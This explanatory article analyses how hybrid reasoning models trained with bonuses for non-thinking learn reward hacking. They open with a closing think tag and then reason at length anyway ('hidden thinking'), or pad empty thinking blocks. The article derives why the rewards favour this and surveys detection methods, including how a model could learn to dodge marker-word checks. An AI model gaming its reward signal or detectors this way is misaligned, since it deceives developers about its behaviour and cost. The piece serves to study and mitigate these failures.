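# Reasoning-token inflation in hybrid reasoning models: hidden and empty thinking as reward hacking

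## What are hybrid reasoning models, and what is reasoning-token inflation?

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can answer a question in two ways using a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning at length, trying approaches and checking them, before it answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly. Liu and Honavar (2026) give a similar definition in *Thinking Leakage* and explain that both modes are useful because explicit reasoning helps on hard mathematical problems, while skipping it makes the model cheaper to run.

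The first reasoning models offered no such choice. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, wrote at length whatever the question and had no built-in way to stop. Researchers call this overthinking. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes it as long, redundant chains of reasoning even for trivial questions, which waste computation and keep the user waiting. The survey lists some early models built to avoid the problem, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron.

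Reasoning-token inflation is growth in reasoning tokens beyond what the chosen mode or the task calls for. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. The most interesting cases arise in training, when a developer gives a model extra reward for skipping the reasoning and the model learns to write it anyway, in a part of the response that the reward program does not check for reasoning.

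### One question in both modes

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one response in each mode to a short problem. The problem is to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction in lowest terms, then add the numerator and the denominator. The fraction is 109/33, so the answer is 142. Opening and closing think tags divide each response into parts.

| Part of the response | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
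|---|---|---|
| Opening think tag | Present | Present |
| Thinking block | 1,342 tokens. The model restates the problem, reaches 109/33, goes back over the arithmetic and ends, "I think that's solid" | Nothing |
| Closing think tag | Present | Present |
| Solution part | 479 tokens. An orderly simplification, then 142 | 579 tokens. An orderly simplification, then 142 |

The thinking block is the text between the two tags. The solution part is everything after the closing tag and is supposed to hold only the worked answer. Here the non-thinking response is about a third as long as the thinking one. However, the two responses come from different models (a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the same model after further training), so this comparison illustrates the saving from turning thinking off but doesn't measure it. The two solution parts are similar in length, as expected if a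 non-thinking response is a solution without the thinking.

In this set-up the opening tag is already in the prompt, so the model's output begins just after it. If the first output token is the closing tag, the thinking block is empty, and the training program labels the response non-thinking. Otherwise, it labels the response thinking. Gan and colleagues use this rule, as did two earlier training methods, AdaptThink and AutoThink. A third, Thinkless, uses a special "short answer" token in the same first position. The mode label that a training program assigns to a response therefore usually depends on one token, although the response can run to thousands more.

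### What the tags do

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a technical tutorial, Raschka calls the tags around a model's reasoning "cosmetic" with respect to reasoning ability. They mark where the reasoning begins and ends, so that a training pipeline can separate it from the answer and a chat interface can hide it. Any other pair of delimiters would work, and by his account a developer could train the same model without any and probably reach similar scores.

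Models learn to use the tags through training. DeepSeek-R1's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. A simple rule set the format reward by checking whether the reasoning was between the tags. Qwen3 learned to answer without thinking mainly by imitation. Its developers fine-tuned it on some examples with a filled thinking block before the answer and others with an empty one. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty block at the start of the response and the model continues from there.

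An empty block is therefore a cue, and the model follows it only to the extent that it was trained to. It can still write a thousand tokens of exploratory reasoning after the block. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Thinking* warns that with the thinking budget at zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash returns no thought content, but "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output. Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when explicitly told to skip to the final answer, while models trained by imitating examples consistently obeyed. Liu and Honavar trained three hybrid models further in non-thinking mode only. As accuracy rose, the responses contained more and more reasoning markers such as "wait" and "alternatively".

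### How current models offer the choice

In late 2026 developers expose the modes in three main ways, and often combine them.

The simplest way to control thinking is an on/off switch. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation describes one for the V4 models, with thinking on by default. Qwen3 and all later models in Alibaba Cloud's Qwen family can also think, and for most of them the user can turn thinking on or off with each request.

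Effort levels give finer control. OpenAI documents a scale from "none" to "max", with the available steps varying by model. Its recent GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't support "none", so they always do some reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google announced in November 2026, has four thinking levels. The default is "high", the second-highest, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

The remaining approach leaves the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude as deciding for each request whether to think and how much, with the user's effort setting as guidance. The settings table in Anthropic's *Thinking* gives no way to turn this off for Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, accepts an off setting, but only at high effort or below. OpenAI's models also adapt within an effort level, spending fewer tokens on simpler tasks.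 GPT-5 had an automatic mode called "Auto", but Raschka judges that it worked badly more often than well, and he could no longer find it in the interface.

A true non-thinking mode remains mostly in open-weight families such as DeepSeek's and Qwen, and in smaller or older closed models. Findings about hybrid models with two cleanly separate modes therefore apply less directly to the newest closed models. The question of cost still applies to them, because Anthropic and OpenAI both bill reasoning tokens as output, including those the user never sees.

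### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Most of the trouble starts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, using a symbolic calculator for mathematics and a compiler or a set of tests for code. The model writes a response, the checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Raschka notes that DeepSeek also tried using the intermediate reasoning in the training signal, but dropped it after finding that it did not help. R1's accuracy reward depended only on the answer, regardless of the reasoning before it.

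The standard algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to the same question from the current model.
2. Score each with the reward program.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's spread, that is, its standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights so that responses with a positive result become more likely and responses with a negative result less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go.

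For a group of K responses with rewards r₁ to r_K, steps 3 and 4 give each response i an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Suppose the model tries a question four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four succeed, each correct response gets only about +0.58, because the mean reward has risen to 0.75. If all four succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

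A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, so a correct response can still come out below average if the others earned more. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the method can't credit a good step separately from the rest. If a response opens with the closing think tag, reasons at length anyway and scores above the group average, the update reinforces both the tag and the reasoning.

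Developers add other terms to the reward, some of which teach effort levels. For example, Raschka describes how Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, set a token budget for each training problem and, on simple checkable tasks, replaced the reward with −1 whenever a response exceeded the budget. Other terms teach the model when to skip thinking, typically through a label bonus, an extra reward for a correct response that carries the non-thinking label.

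### Reward hacking, and two ways for a label to be wrong

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. The model does not have to plan this. If a sampled response scores well for the wrong reason, GRPO makes similar responses more common. This can happen whenever the reward program measures something different from what the designers wanted. The difference is easy to find in hybrid models, because the designers care about how much reasoning a response contains, but the program checks a tag.

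The label and the contents can come apart in either direction.

| | Much reasoning in the response | Little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled thinking** | Thinking mode as intended | Empty thinking |
| **Labelled non-thinking** | Hidden thinking | Non-thinking mode as intended |

Hidden thinking is exploratory, self-checking reasoning inside a response labelled non-thinking. Gan and colleagues give an example from a model trained with AutoThink. The problem is to find how many minutes a woman's morning outing takes, including a nine-kilometre walk and a stop at a coffee shop. The model's first token is the closing think tag, so the response counts as non-thinking. The model then reasons at length, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and partway through it produces a second closing think tag, as if it were ending a thinking block. Its final answer, 204 minutes, is correct,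 and the response earns the higher reward that AutoThink gives for answers reached without thinking.

In empty thinking, conversely, the thinking block is blank, padded or formulaic and contains little or no reasoning, but the response still earns a reward for visible effort. The incentive is clear in a format reward like DeepSeek-R1's, because a rule that checks for text between two tags doesn't test whether that text contains any reasoning. Padding is literally token inflation because it adds tokens without adding reasoning. A blank block adds hardly any tokens but inflates the appearance of effort.

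Several groups have reported hidden thinking in hybrid models, and outsiders can look for it in any response they can read. Empty thinking is much less documented. This is probably partly because Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning and OpenAI's interface does not return the raw reasoning either, so nobody outside those companies can inspect the reasoning blocks.

A thinking block can also appear empty for two reasons that don't involve reward hacking. In non-thinking mode, the block is empty by design and earns no reward for effort. Many Claude models also return an empty thinking field by default because Anthropic omits the text from the reply, but the model has still done the reasoning and the customer still pays for it.

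Gan and colleagues propose "Thinking-Based Non-Thinking" (TNT) as a remedy for hidden thinking, although the name could be mistaken for a description of the problem, a non-thinking response that contains thinking. TNT limits the length of non-thinking responses. It is "thinking-based" because it works out the limit for each question from the solution parts of the model's own thinking-mode responses.

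## Why does a bonus for not thinking teach a model to hide its thinking?

Developers use a label bonus because long reasoning usually adds little accuracy on easy questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdaptThink* before designing their training method. They had a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer 500 competition mathematics problems, 16 times each with thinking and 16 times without. The two modes were about equally accurate on the three easiest of five difficulty levels, and the non-thinking responses did slightly better on the easiest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, thinking raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.9% but increased the average response from 283 tokens to 682. The accuracy gap became large only on hard problems, such as the 30 olympiad-level problems of AIME 2024, where the model scored 53.5% with thinking and 24.2% without.

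A developer would therefore like the model to skip thinking on easy questions and keep it for hard ones. Telling it to do so in the prompt doesn't seem to work. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) added a sentence asking a similar model to decide whether to continue thinking based on the question's difficulty, and found no meaningful selectivity. With ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness, GRPO had almost no non-thinking responses to reinforce, because Zhang and colleagues' starting model almost never began a response with the closing think tag. Training therefore has to get the model to produce such responses and then reward them.

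### AutoThink's prompt and reward

AutoThink, a method from Tu and colleagues, gets its non-thinking responses from an "ellipsis prompt". The prompt normally ends with an opening think tag, and AutoThink adds a line containing three dots after it. Even without further training, the model then sometimes closes the thinking block at once and sometimes writes a full derivation first. On the 1.5-billion-weight distilled model, this change alone cut the average response across five benchmarks from 10,633 tokens to 7,453, and average accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.2%. However, the model was about as likely to skip thinking on hard problems as on easy ones.

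The judgement is supposed to come from the reward. AutoThink's basic version has four values:

| Mode label | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The label bonus is the extra point for a correct non-thinking response. The −1 discourages the model from skipping thinking when it would then get the answer wrong. The first token determines the label and the final answer determines correctness, so the rewards in the table don't depend on the text in between.

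The response about the woman's morning walk, which Gan and colleagues published as their example of the hack, scores 2 under this table. It starts with a closing tag, followed by reasoning full of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a second closing tag, and the answer. Without the first tag, it would have the layout of an ordinary thinking-mode response and score 1. Adding that one token doubles the reward, and the second tag doesn't lower it because the program only checks the first.

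Tu and colleagues' paper includes a milder case, in which the model must rotate one complex number around another and the right answer is 6 − 5i. The original model, prompted not to think, used 308 tokens and answered 3 − 2i. After AutoThink training, the model answered correctly in both modes, using 2,841 tokens in thinking mode and 1,013 in non-thinking mode. The non-thinking response starts "Okay, so I need to find the point", which is also how the model starts its thinking blocks, and later includes "Let me compute". Whether this counts as hidden thinking is debatable, since the printed parts show no backtracking, but the response is over three times as long as the original model's. AutoThink's reward would be −1 for the original model's wrong answer, 1 for the correct answer in thinking mode and 2 for the correct answer in non-thinking mode.

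Tu and colleagues list reward hacking as the first limitation of their work. They note that the model may put its reasoning after the closing tag, and suggest that future versions penalise reasoning-like text there.

### The incentive, worked out

Some simple algebra shows which kind of response these rewards favour. This is a derivation from the published rewards, not an experimental result.

Let p be the model's chance of getting a question right when it thinks, and q its chance when it answers directly. Assume for now that thinking is equally useful on either side of the closing tag. The expected rewards are:

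- **Open thinking** (labelled thinking): 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- **Direct answer** (labelled non-thinking, with no reasoning): 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1
- **Hidden thinking** (labelled non-thinking, with reasoning): 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Suppose the model's accuracy is p = 0.8 with thinking and q = 0.4 without it. Open thinking then has an expected reward of 0.8 and a direct answer 0.2, so a model limited to those two options would think openly, which is what the designers want when thinking doubles accuracy. Hidden thinking has a higher expected reward than either, at 1.4.

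Hidden thinking earns a higher expected reward than a direct answer whenever p > q, that is, whenever thinking helps at all. The difference is 3(p − q), so the model gains little on questions it nearly always gets right either way. Hidden thinking earns more than open thinking whenever 3p − 1 > p, which simplifies to p > 1/2.

This result depends little on the assumption that hidden and open thinking are equally accurate. If hidden thinking were right with a lower probability h, it would still earn more reward on average than open thinking as long as h exceeded (1 + p)/3. When p is 0.8, that threshold is 0.6, so hiding its thinking could lower the model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and still be the better-rewarded choice.

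For realistic values, the table uses Tu and colleagues' accuracy figures for the 1.5-billion-weight model before training. It takes p from the standard prompt and q from a prompt that tells the model it has finished thinking. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Benchmark | p | q | Open thinking | Direct answer | Hidden thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.831 | 0.704 | 0.83 | 1.11 | **1.49** |
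| AMC23 | 0.625 | 0.490 | 0.63 | 0.47 | **0.88** |
| Olympiad | 0.437 | 0.331 | **0.44** | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| AIME24 | 0.275 | 0.158 | **0.28** | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Minerva | 0.260 | 0.191 | **0.26** | −0.43 | −0.22 |

On MATH, the bonus works as designed if hiding is impossible, because a direct answer is worth more than open thinking. AMC23 is more worrying because, by the designers' own numbers, open thinking is worth more than a direct answer there, but the option of hiding reverses the choice of label. These values are averages over whole benchmarks, so some AIME24 questions will have a p well above 1/2 and some MATH questions will have a p below 1/2. The q values may also be too high. Responses to the no-thinking prompt averaged 5,793 tokens on AIME24, which is very long for a direct answer, so some probably already contained reasoning.

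### What one training update does

Expected rewards show where training is heading, but GRPO compares only the few responses it samples. Suppose it samples four responses to one question: a correct one with hidden thinking, a correct one with open thinking, a wrong one with open thinking, and a wrong direct answer. Their rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
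|---|---|---|
| Hidden thinking, correct | 2 | +1.34 |
| Open thinking, correct | 1 | +0.45 |
| Open thinking, wrong | 0 | −0.45 |
| Direct answer, wrong | −1 | −1.34 |

Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the update makes the whole hidden-thinking response more likely, including the "Wait" and the "Alternatively". The best and worst responses both begin with the closing tag, so their effects on that token's probability roughly cancel. The effects of the two open-thinking responses on their first token also cancel if they begin with the same word. This group therefore hardly changes how often the model chooses the non-thinking label, but it makes the model more likely to reason after choosing it and less likely to answer directly.

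Now suppose the direct answer had been right. The rewards would be 2, 1, 0 and 2, and the advantages about +0.90, −0.30, −1.51 and +0.90. The correct open-thinking response is below average, so training makes it less likely. Hidden thinking and the direct answer earn the same reward, so when the model can answer a question directly, the basic reward doesn't favor doing so over hidden thinking, even though the reasoning is useless there.

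AutoThink's third and last training stage adds a small term that favours shorter correct responses. With the published setting, a correct response one standard deviation longer than the average correct response loses about 0.05 points, while the non-thinking label is worth a whole point.

GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so the model must occasionally produce hidden thinking by chance. This condition is easy to meet for a model trained to produce long reasoning, and the ellipsis prompt makes early closing tags common.

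### Why the habit can spread to hard questions

On hard questions, where p is below 1/2, the basic reward favours open thinking. A model that maximised its reward on each question would hide its thinking on medium questions and think openly on hard ones.

The trained models don't fully match the incentive calculation. Gan and colleagues tested the AutoThink model from the end of the first stage on AIME24, where it got only 27.1% of answers right. It still labelled 22.8% of its responses non-thinking, and those averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its thinking-mode responses. According to the calculation, the model should have done most of that reasoning in thinking mode.

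One likely reason is that the model makes two choices, and the threshold of 1/2 applies only to the first. It chooses the label with its first token, before it has worked on the problem, so it can only guess at the difficulty. If it underestimates the difficulty and starts with the closing tag, the label is fixed. It then has to choose between hidden thinking and a direct answer, and hidden thinking has a higher expected reward whenever p exceeds q, however hard the question is. In the AIME24 row above, both expected rewards are negative, but hidden thinking's is higher, at −0.18 compared with −0.53 for a direct answer.

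The model also uses the same weights for all questions, so if training on medium questions strengthens its tendency to reason after an early closing tag, that tendency probably carries over to hard questions. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested it directly, for example by training only on medium questions and then measuring hidden thinking on hard ones.

A third reason is specific to AutoThink. Tu and colleagues found that under the basic reward the model soon stopped using non-thinking mode altogether, which is called mode collapse. Judging by the formulas, this may be because early non-thinking responses, presumably mostly real direct answers, earn much less than open thinking on the table's harder benchmarks. The model can therefore stop using non-thinking mode before it learns to write reasoning after the closing tag.

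To prevent this, the first stage of AutoThink adjusts the rewards according to the share of each label in the training batch. When more than half of the batch carries the thinking label, thinking responses receive less reward. At step 100 of training, the share was 62%. With the published settings, a correct thinking response in such a batch receives about 0.75 instead of 1, and a wrong one about −0.25 instead of 0. The expected reward for open thinking is then about p − 0.25, and hidden thinking has a higher expected reward once p exceeds about 0.38 instead of 0.5. The adjustment therefore widens the range of questions on which hiding is rewarded, but a typical AIME24 question still falls outside it. The adjustment also keeps non-thinking labels in use without checking whether those responses contain hidden thinking. If non-thinking labels become too common, it reduces their rewards instead.

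The basic reward doesn't always cause mode collapse, though. Gan and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same four reward values and no balancing, and it kept producing non-thinking responses, but these contained more and more reasoning as training went on. The two runs differed in batch size and maximum response length, but neither paper explains why one model stopped using the non-thinking label while the other kept using it and reasoned anyway.

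### AdaptThink's smaller bonus

AdaptThink starts from a more careful statement of the goal. Zhang and colleagues want to maximise the share of non-thinking responses on condition that accuracy doesn't fall below that of the original model. They turn the condition into a penalty and arrive at this score for each response y to a question x:

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{first token is the closing think tag}] + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

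The bracketed term is 1 if the response begins with the closing tag and 0 otherwise. R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R̄_ref is the original model's average accuracy on the same question. The bonus δ is 0.05 by default. Unlike AutoThink's bonus, it goes to wrong answers as well as right ones. At this size, though, it can't make up for much lost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training will favour non-thinking only when a question is easy enough for the accuracy gap between the modes to be smaller than δ. This is correct if non-thinking responses contain no thinking. But their condition uses the accuracy of all responses labelled non-thinking, and hidden thinking raises that accuracy. A question can therefore meet the condition because it is easy or because the model has started reasoning after the tag.

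The same derivation gives expected scores of p for open thinking, q + δ for a direct answer and p + δ for hidden thinking, leaving out R̄_ref because it is the same for all three. With p = 0.8, q = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, these are 0.80, 0.45 and 0.85. Hidden thinking scores higher than open thinking at any level of difficulty, since AdaptThink has no extra penalty for a wrong non-thinking answer and so no threshold at 1/2. Its advantage is only 0.05 over open thinking and 0.40 over a direct answer, with the latter coming entirely from the reward for being correct.

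AdaptThink's training program forces half of the responses to every question to begin with the closing tag and the other half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright", so that the model sees both modes. Even on a hard question, then, half of the responses are labelled non-thinking, whether or not the model would have chosen that mode. Within that half, the model can score better only by being right more often, and reasoning after the tag is an obvious way to do that. Making δ smaller doesn't remove this pressure. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also finds that a reward for correctness alone can push a model towards thinking-like responses, so the bonus isn't the only cause.

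What δ clearly does control is how often the model uses the label. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with several values of it:

| δ | Share of AIME 2024 responses labelled non-thinking | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 34.8% | 9,279 |
| 0.02 | 21.3% | 31.3% | 8,696 |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 31.0% | 6,679 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 26.7% | 5,301 |

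With no bonus, the model still chose non-thinking for 70% of GSM8K problems and half of the competition problems, and its accuracy on all three test sets was higher than with any bonus tested. So the bonus is least necessary on easy questions, where skipping thinking is sensible. It changes the label most on hard questions, where a direct answer is most likely to fail, so the model has a strong incentive to hide its thinking. The bonus does save tokens, which is useful if the developer is willing to give up some accuracy.

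Zhang and colleagues checked for hidden thinking, found a slight increase in one of their two models, and suggested giving zero reward to responses that contain it. According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink also limits the length of non-thinking responses, which makes it harder for a model to hide long reasoning in them.

### Label bonuses in 2026

Developers of newer methods still pay for the label, with more safeguards. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, train a model to answer questions that take several searches. Before each search and before the final answer, the model can either write its reasoning in a thinking block or put only the words "no_think" there. In its basic form, the reward for a complete attempt is:

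$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{answer}} \ge \tau] \cdot \omega \cdot r_{\text{answer}} \cdot \min(n \cdot r_0,\, 1)$$

Here r_answer is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the reference answer. The number of skipped thinking blocks is n, and r₀ is the credit for each. The main experiments also give a skip at the first step much more weight than later skips. An attempt earns no bonus unless its answer meets the correctness threshold τ, set at 0.6. The total credit for skipping is capped at 1, and ω, set at 0.2, limits the whole bonus to a fifth of the answer reward.

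These safeguards help keep the model from skipping too much thinking. The average answer score fell from 60.7 to 56.2 out of 100 when Wang and colleagues removed the ceiling, and to 58.4 when they lowered the gate to 0.2. They warn that without the ceiling, the bonus can dominate training and encourage reward hacking.

Neither safeguard addresses hidden thinking. A response that reasons outside the thinking block still passes the gate if its answer is right, and it is more likely to be right than a direct answer. Suppose that each answer is either fully right or fully wrong and that the model collects the maximum bonus. Open thinking then has an expected reward of p, a direct answer 1.2q and hidden thinking 1.2p. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.4, these are 0.80, 0.48 and 0.96. The ceiling reduces the bonus, but hidden thinking still has the highest expected reward whenever thinking improves accuracy.

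The answer score happens to discourage the model from hiding its reasoning in the answer. It compares the whole answer with a short reference, so a model that reasoned at length there would score badly and miss the gate. The reward has no such check on text between the thinking block and the next search query.

There is no evidence that AdaptR1's model exploits this, and the incentive to do so may be small. On four of the six test sets it skipped nearly every thinking block, and its answer scores were slightly higher than those of the comparable model that always thinks. If p and q are nearly equal, hiding the thinking gains nothing. The thinking blocks were also short, averaging about 100 tokens, compared with thousands in the mathematics experiments. Still, Wang and colleagues' headline saving of 70% counts only "think tokens", so it wouldn't show whether reasoning had moved elsewhere.

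*When2Think* (2026) replaces a separate bonus for non-thinking with a single efficiency bonus for correct responses in both modes, because larger non-thinking bonuses tended to lower accuracy in its experiments. Another component controls how much of the efficiency bonus thinking responses receive. This design should weaken the incentive to hide thinking, since a model can earn at least part of the bonus while thinking openly. However, the stated reasons for the change were accuracy and more stable training, not hidden thinking.

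## How is hidden thinking detected, and how common is it?

A reward program that checks only the first token and the final answer can't tell a direct answer from hidden thinking. Researchers look for hidden thinking afterwards, in the text between the two. They use four tests: the length of the response, words typical of reasoning, a second closing think tag, and the verdict of another language model. All four make mistakes, and some of the published rates depend heavily on which test produced them. (Liu and Honavar also measure hidden thinking from the model's internal activations, which is a different kind of evidence.)

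### Response length

A non-thinking response should be about as long as a solution part, so a much longer one probably contains something else, but the expected length is hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues forced the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, before any further training, to leave its thinking block empty. Its responses averaged 280 tokens on GSM8K, 658 on the 500 competition problems of MATH500, and 2,190 on AIME 2024. With the no-thinking prompt that Tu and colleagues used, the same model averaged 5,793 tokens on AIME 2024. The expected length therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the experimenter turns thinking off.

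No single threshold suits all questions either. The distilled DeepSeek model's chain of thought about the nested fraction was 1,342 tokens long, shorter than the model's average non-thinking response on AIME. A 2,000-token threshold would miss that chain of thought if the model wrote it after the closing tag, and would flag many AIME responses that may be plain solutions. Gan and colleagues raise the same objection to fixed length caps.

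Long responses don't always contain reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with no thinking mode, on MATH500. Its responses averaged 2,364 tokens, but words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" appeared only seven times in the whole evaluation.

Some models also get stuck repeating themselves. Liu and Honavar found such loops in 31.7% of the non-thinking responses of MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model with about 8 billion weights. After GRPO training in non-thinking mode, only 1.6% of responses looped. The average length fell from 10,268 tokens to 8,812, while reasoning markers rose from 3.76 to 7.30 per thousand tokens. Hidden thinking therefore nearly doubled when measured by wording, even though it decreased slightly when measured by length.

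### Reasoning markers

Most of the evidence comes from counting marker words, but researchers count them in different ways. Gan and colleagues report how often words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check" appear, as a percentage of non-thinking responses. Liu and Honavar divide the number of markers by the number of tokens. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* gives totals for a whole test set.

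These measures aren't interchangeable. The percentage of responses with a marker counts a response with one "wait" the same as one with fifty, and it rises with response length even if the rate of markers per token stays the same. For example, if a model writes one marker per 2,000 tokens on average, at random, about 33% of its 800-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 95% of its 6,000-token responses.

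The choice of words matters even more. Liu and Honavar made separate lists for Qwen3 and MiniCPM from words that each model writes in its thinking blocks. The lists have 13 and 11 words, with none in common. The table gives the number of listed words per thousand words of thinking-mode text.

| | Qwen3 list | MiniCPM list |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, alternatively | since, moreover, suppose, hence, recall |
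| Qwen3-8B | 18.81 | 12.58 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 5.13 | 18.73 |

Liu and Honavar are right that either model's marker list alone would miss most of the other model's markers. The Qwen3 list would miss almost four-fifths of MiniCPM's markers, and the MiniCPM list would miss about 60% of Qwen3's. Their description of the two vocabularies as close to disjoint in practice is a little strong, given how often Qwen3 uses MiniCPM's words.

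They combined the lists. This catches more reasoning but also more ordinary mathematics, because "since", "hence" and "suppose" are common in written proofs. A count from the combined list therefore means little without a comparison. Before further training, Qwen3-8B wrote 3.08 of these words per thousand tokens in non-thinking mode and 18.30 in thinking mode. The list does separate the modes, but some of the words counted in non-thinking mode are probably normal prose. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their trained models with the original model's non-thinking responses and solution parts.

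Even a well-chosen word list produces false positives and false negatives. "Wait" can appear in a word problem about a bus queue, and a model can try an approach, drop it and start another without using any listed word. The AutoThink response about rotating a complex number is a borderline case, since it is long but has no "Wait" in its printed parts.

The test would also become less reliable if developers trained against it. A program applying the penalty Tu and colleagues suggest would most easily recognise reasoning-like text by its marker words, so a model trained that way could learn to avoid the words and keep the reasoning. As far as their published rewards show, none of the models compared below was trained with such a penalty, so this problem shouldn't affect the results.

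### A second closing tag

A proper non-thinking response contains one closing think tag, right at the start. If another appears later, the model has probably treated the text in between as a thinking block. This happened in the response about the woman's morning walk.

This test needs no word list and works in any language. A false alarm is unlikely unless the question is about think tags. But a model can reason after the first tag and never produce a second, so the test probably misses many cases. Gan and colleagues use it to explain one example and don't report how often a second tag appears. The second tag would also be the easiest sign for training to remove, because omitting one token has no downside for the model.

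### A language model as judge

A language model can judge what a response does instead of which words it uses. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort responses into three classes:

- **No reasoning:** the response answers directly.
- **Implicit reasoning:** the thinking block is empty, but the visible output contains a chain of thought or reflection.
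- **Explicit reasoning:** the chain of thought is inside the thinking block.

Implicit reasoning is close to what hidden thinking means here. The paper states that the judge found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of Qwen3's non-thinking responses. But *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents the same percentages as how often the judge agreed with the marker count on responses the count had already flagged.

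In the judged evaluation of Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the non-thinking responses contained 113 marker words in total, so at most 23% of the 500 responses contained one. If the judge found implicit reasoning in 92% of *all* responses, then most of those responses had no marker words, and either marker counts miss most hidden thinking or the judge reports it too readily. If the 92% applies only to responses flagged for marker words, the result confirms that these words usually accompany reasoning but doesn't show how much reasoning the unflagged responses contain.

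The judge could well mistake ordinary step-by-step solutions for hidden thinking, because such solutions are chains of thought in the usual sense and the definition of implicit reasoning doesn't clearly exclude them. One piece of evidence against this is that the judge consistently returned "no reasoning" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, although that model's MATH500 responses averaged 703 tokens and so presumably showed some working.

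This control is imperfect because Qwen3's non-thinking responses start with an empty thinking block and Qwen2.5's don't. The definition of implicit reasoning mentions an empty block, so if the judge could see the tags, it may have taken the block as a cue. A stricter control would put an empty block in front of the solution parts of Qwen3's own thinking-mode responses and run the judge on those.

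### Released models compared

Gan and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of models trained with label bonuses. They tested the released versions of AutoThink, AdaptThink and Thinkless, all based on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, alongside their own TNT model on five sets of mathematics problems: AIME24, AIME25, Minerva, AMC23 and Olympiad. The table's three middle columns are unweighted averages over these benchmarks.

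| Model | Labelled non-thinking | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, thinking | AIME24: labelled non-thinking | AIME24: tokens, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink stage 1 | 32% | 5,876 | 9,712 | 22.8% | 10,845 |
| AutoThink stage 2 | 43% | 5,983 | 10,760 | 19.0% | 7,870 |
| AutoThink stage 3 | 29% | 2,570 | 7,413 | 13.3% | 4,537 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0 | 20% | 3,246 | 8,294 | 11.3% | 5,468 |
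| AdaptThink, δ = 0.02 | 55% | 4,103 | 7,856 | 42.9% | 6,549 |
| AdaptThink, δ = 0.05 | 62% | 2,281 | 9,104 | 44.2% | 4,076 |
| Thinkless | 2% | 402 | 8,761 | 0% | none |
| TNT | 13% | 837 | 6,736 | 1.7% | 995 |

Thinkless gave no non-thinking responses on either AIME set, so its 402 tokens are an average over the other three benchmarks.

The extreme case is AutoThink's stage 1 model on AIME24, where its non-thinking responses were only 9% shorter than its thinking ones (10,845 tokens compared with 11,976). They were also about five times as long as the 2,190 tokens that Zhang and colleagues got from the untrained model with an empty block. Part of that gap may come from the token limits, which were 32,000 in Gan and colleagues' tests and 16,000 in Zhang and colleagues'. On the other four benchmarks, the stage 1 model's non-thinking responses were 28% to 62% shorter than its thinking ones.

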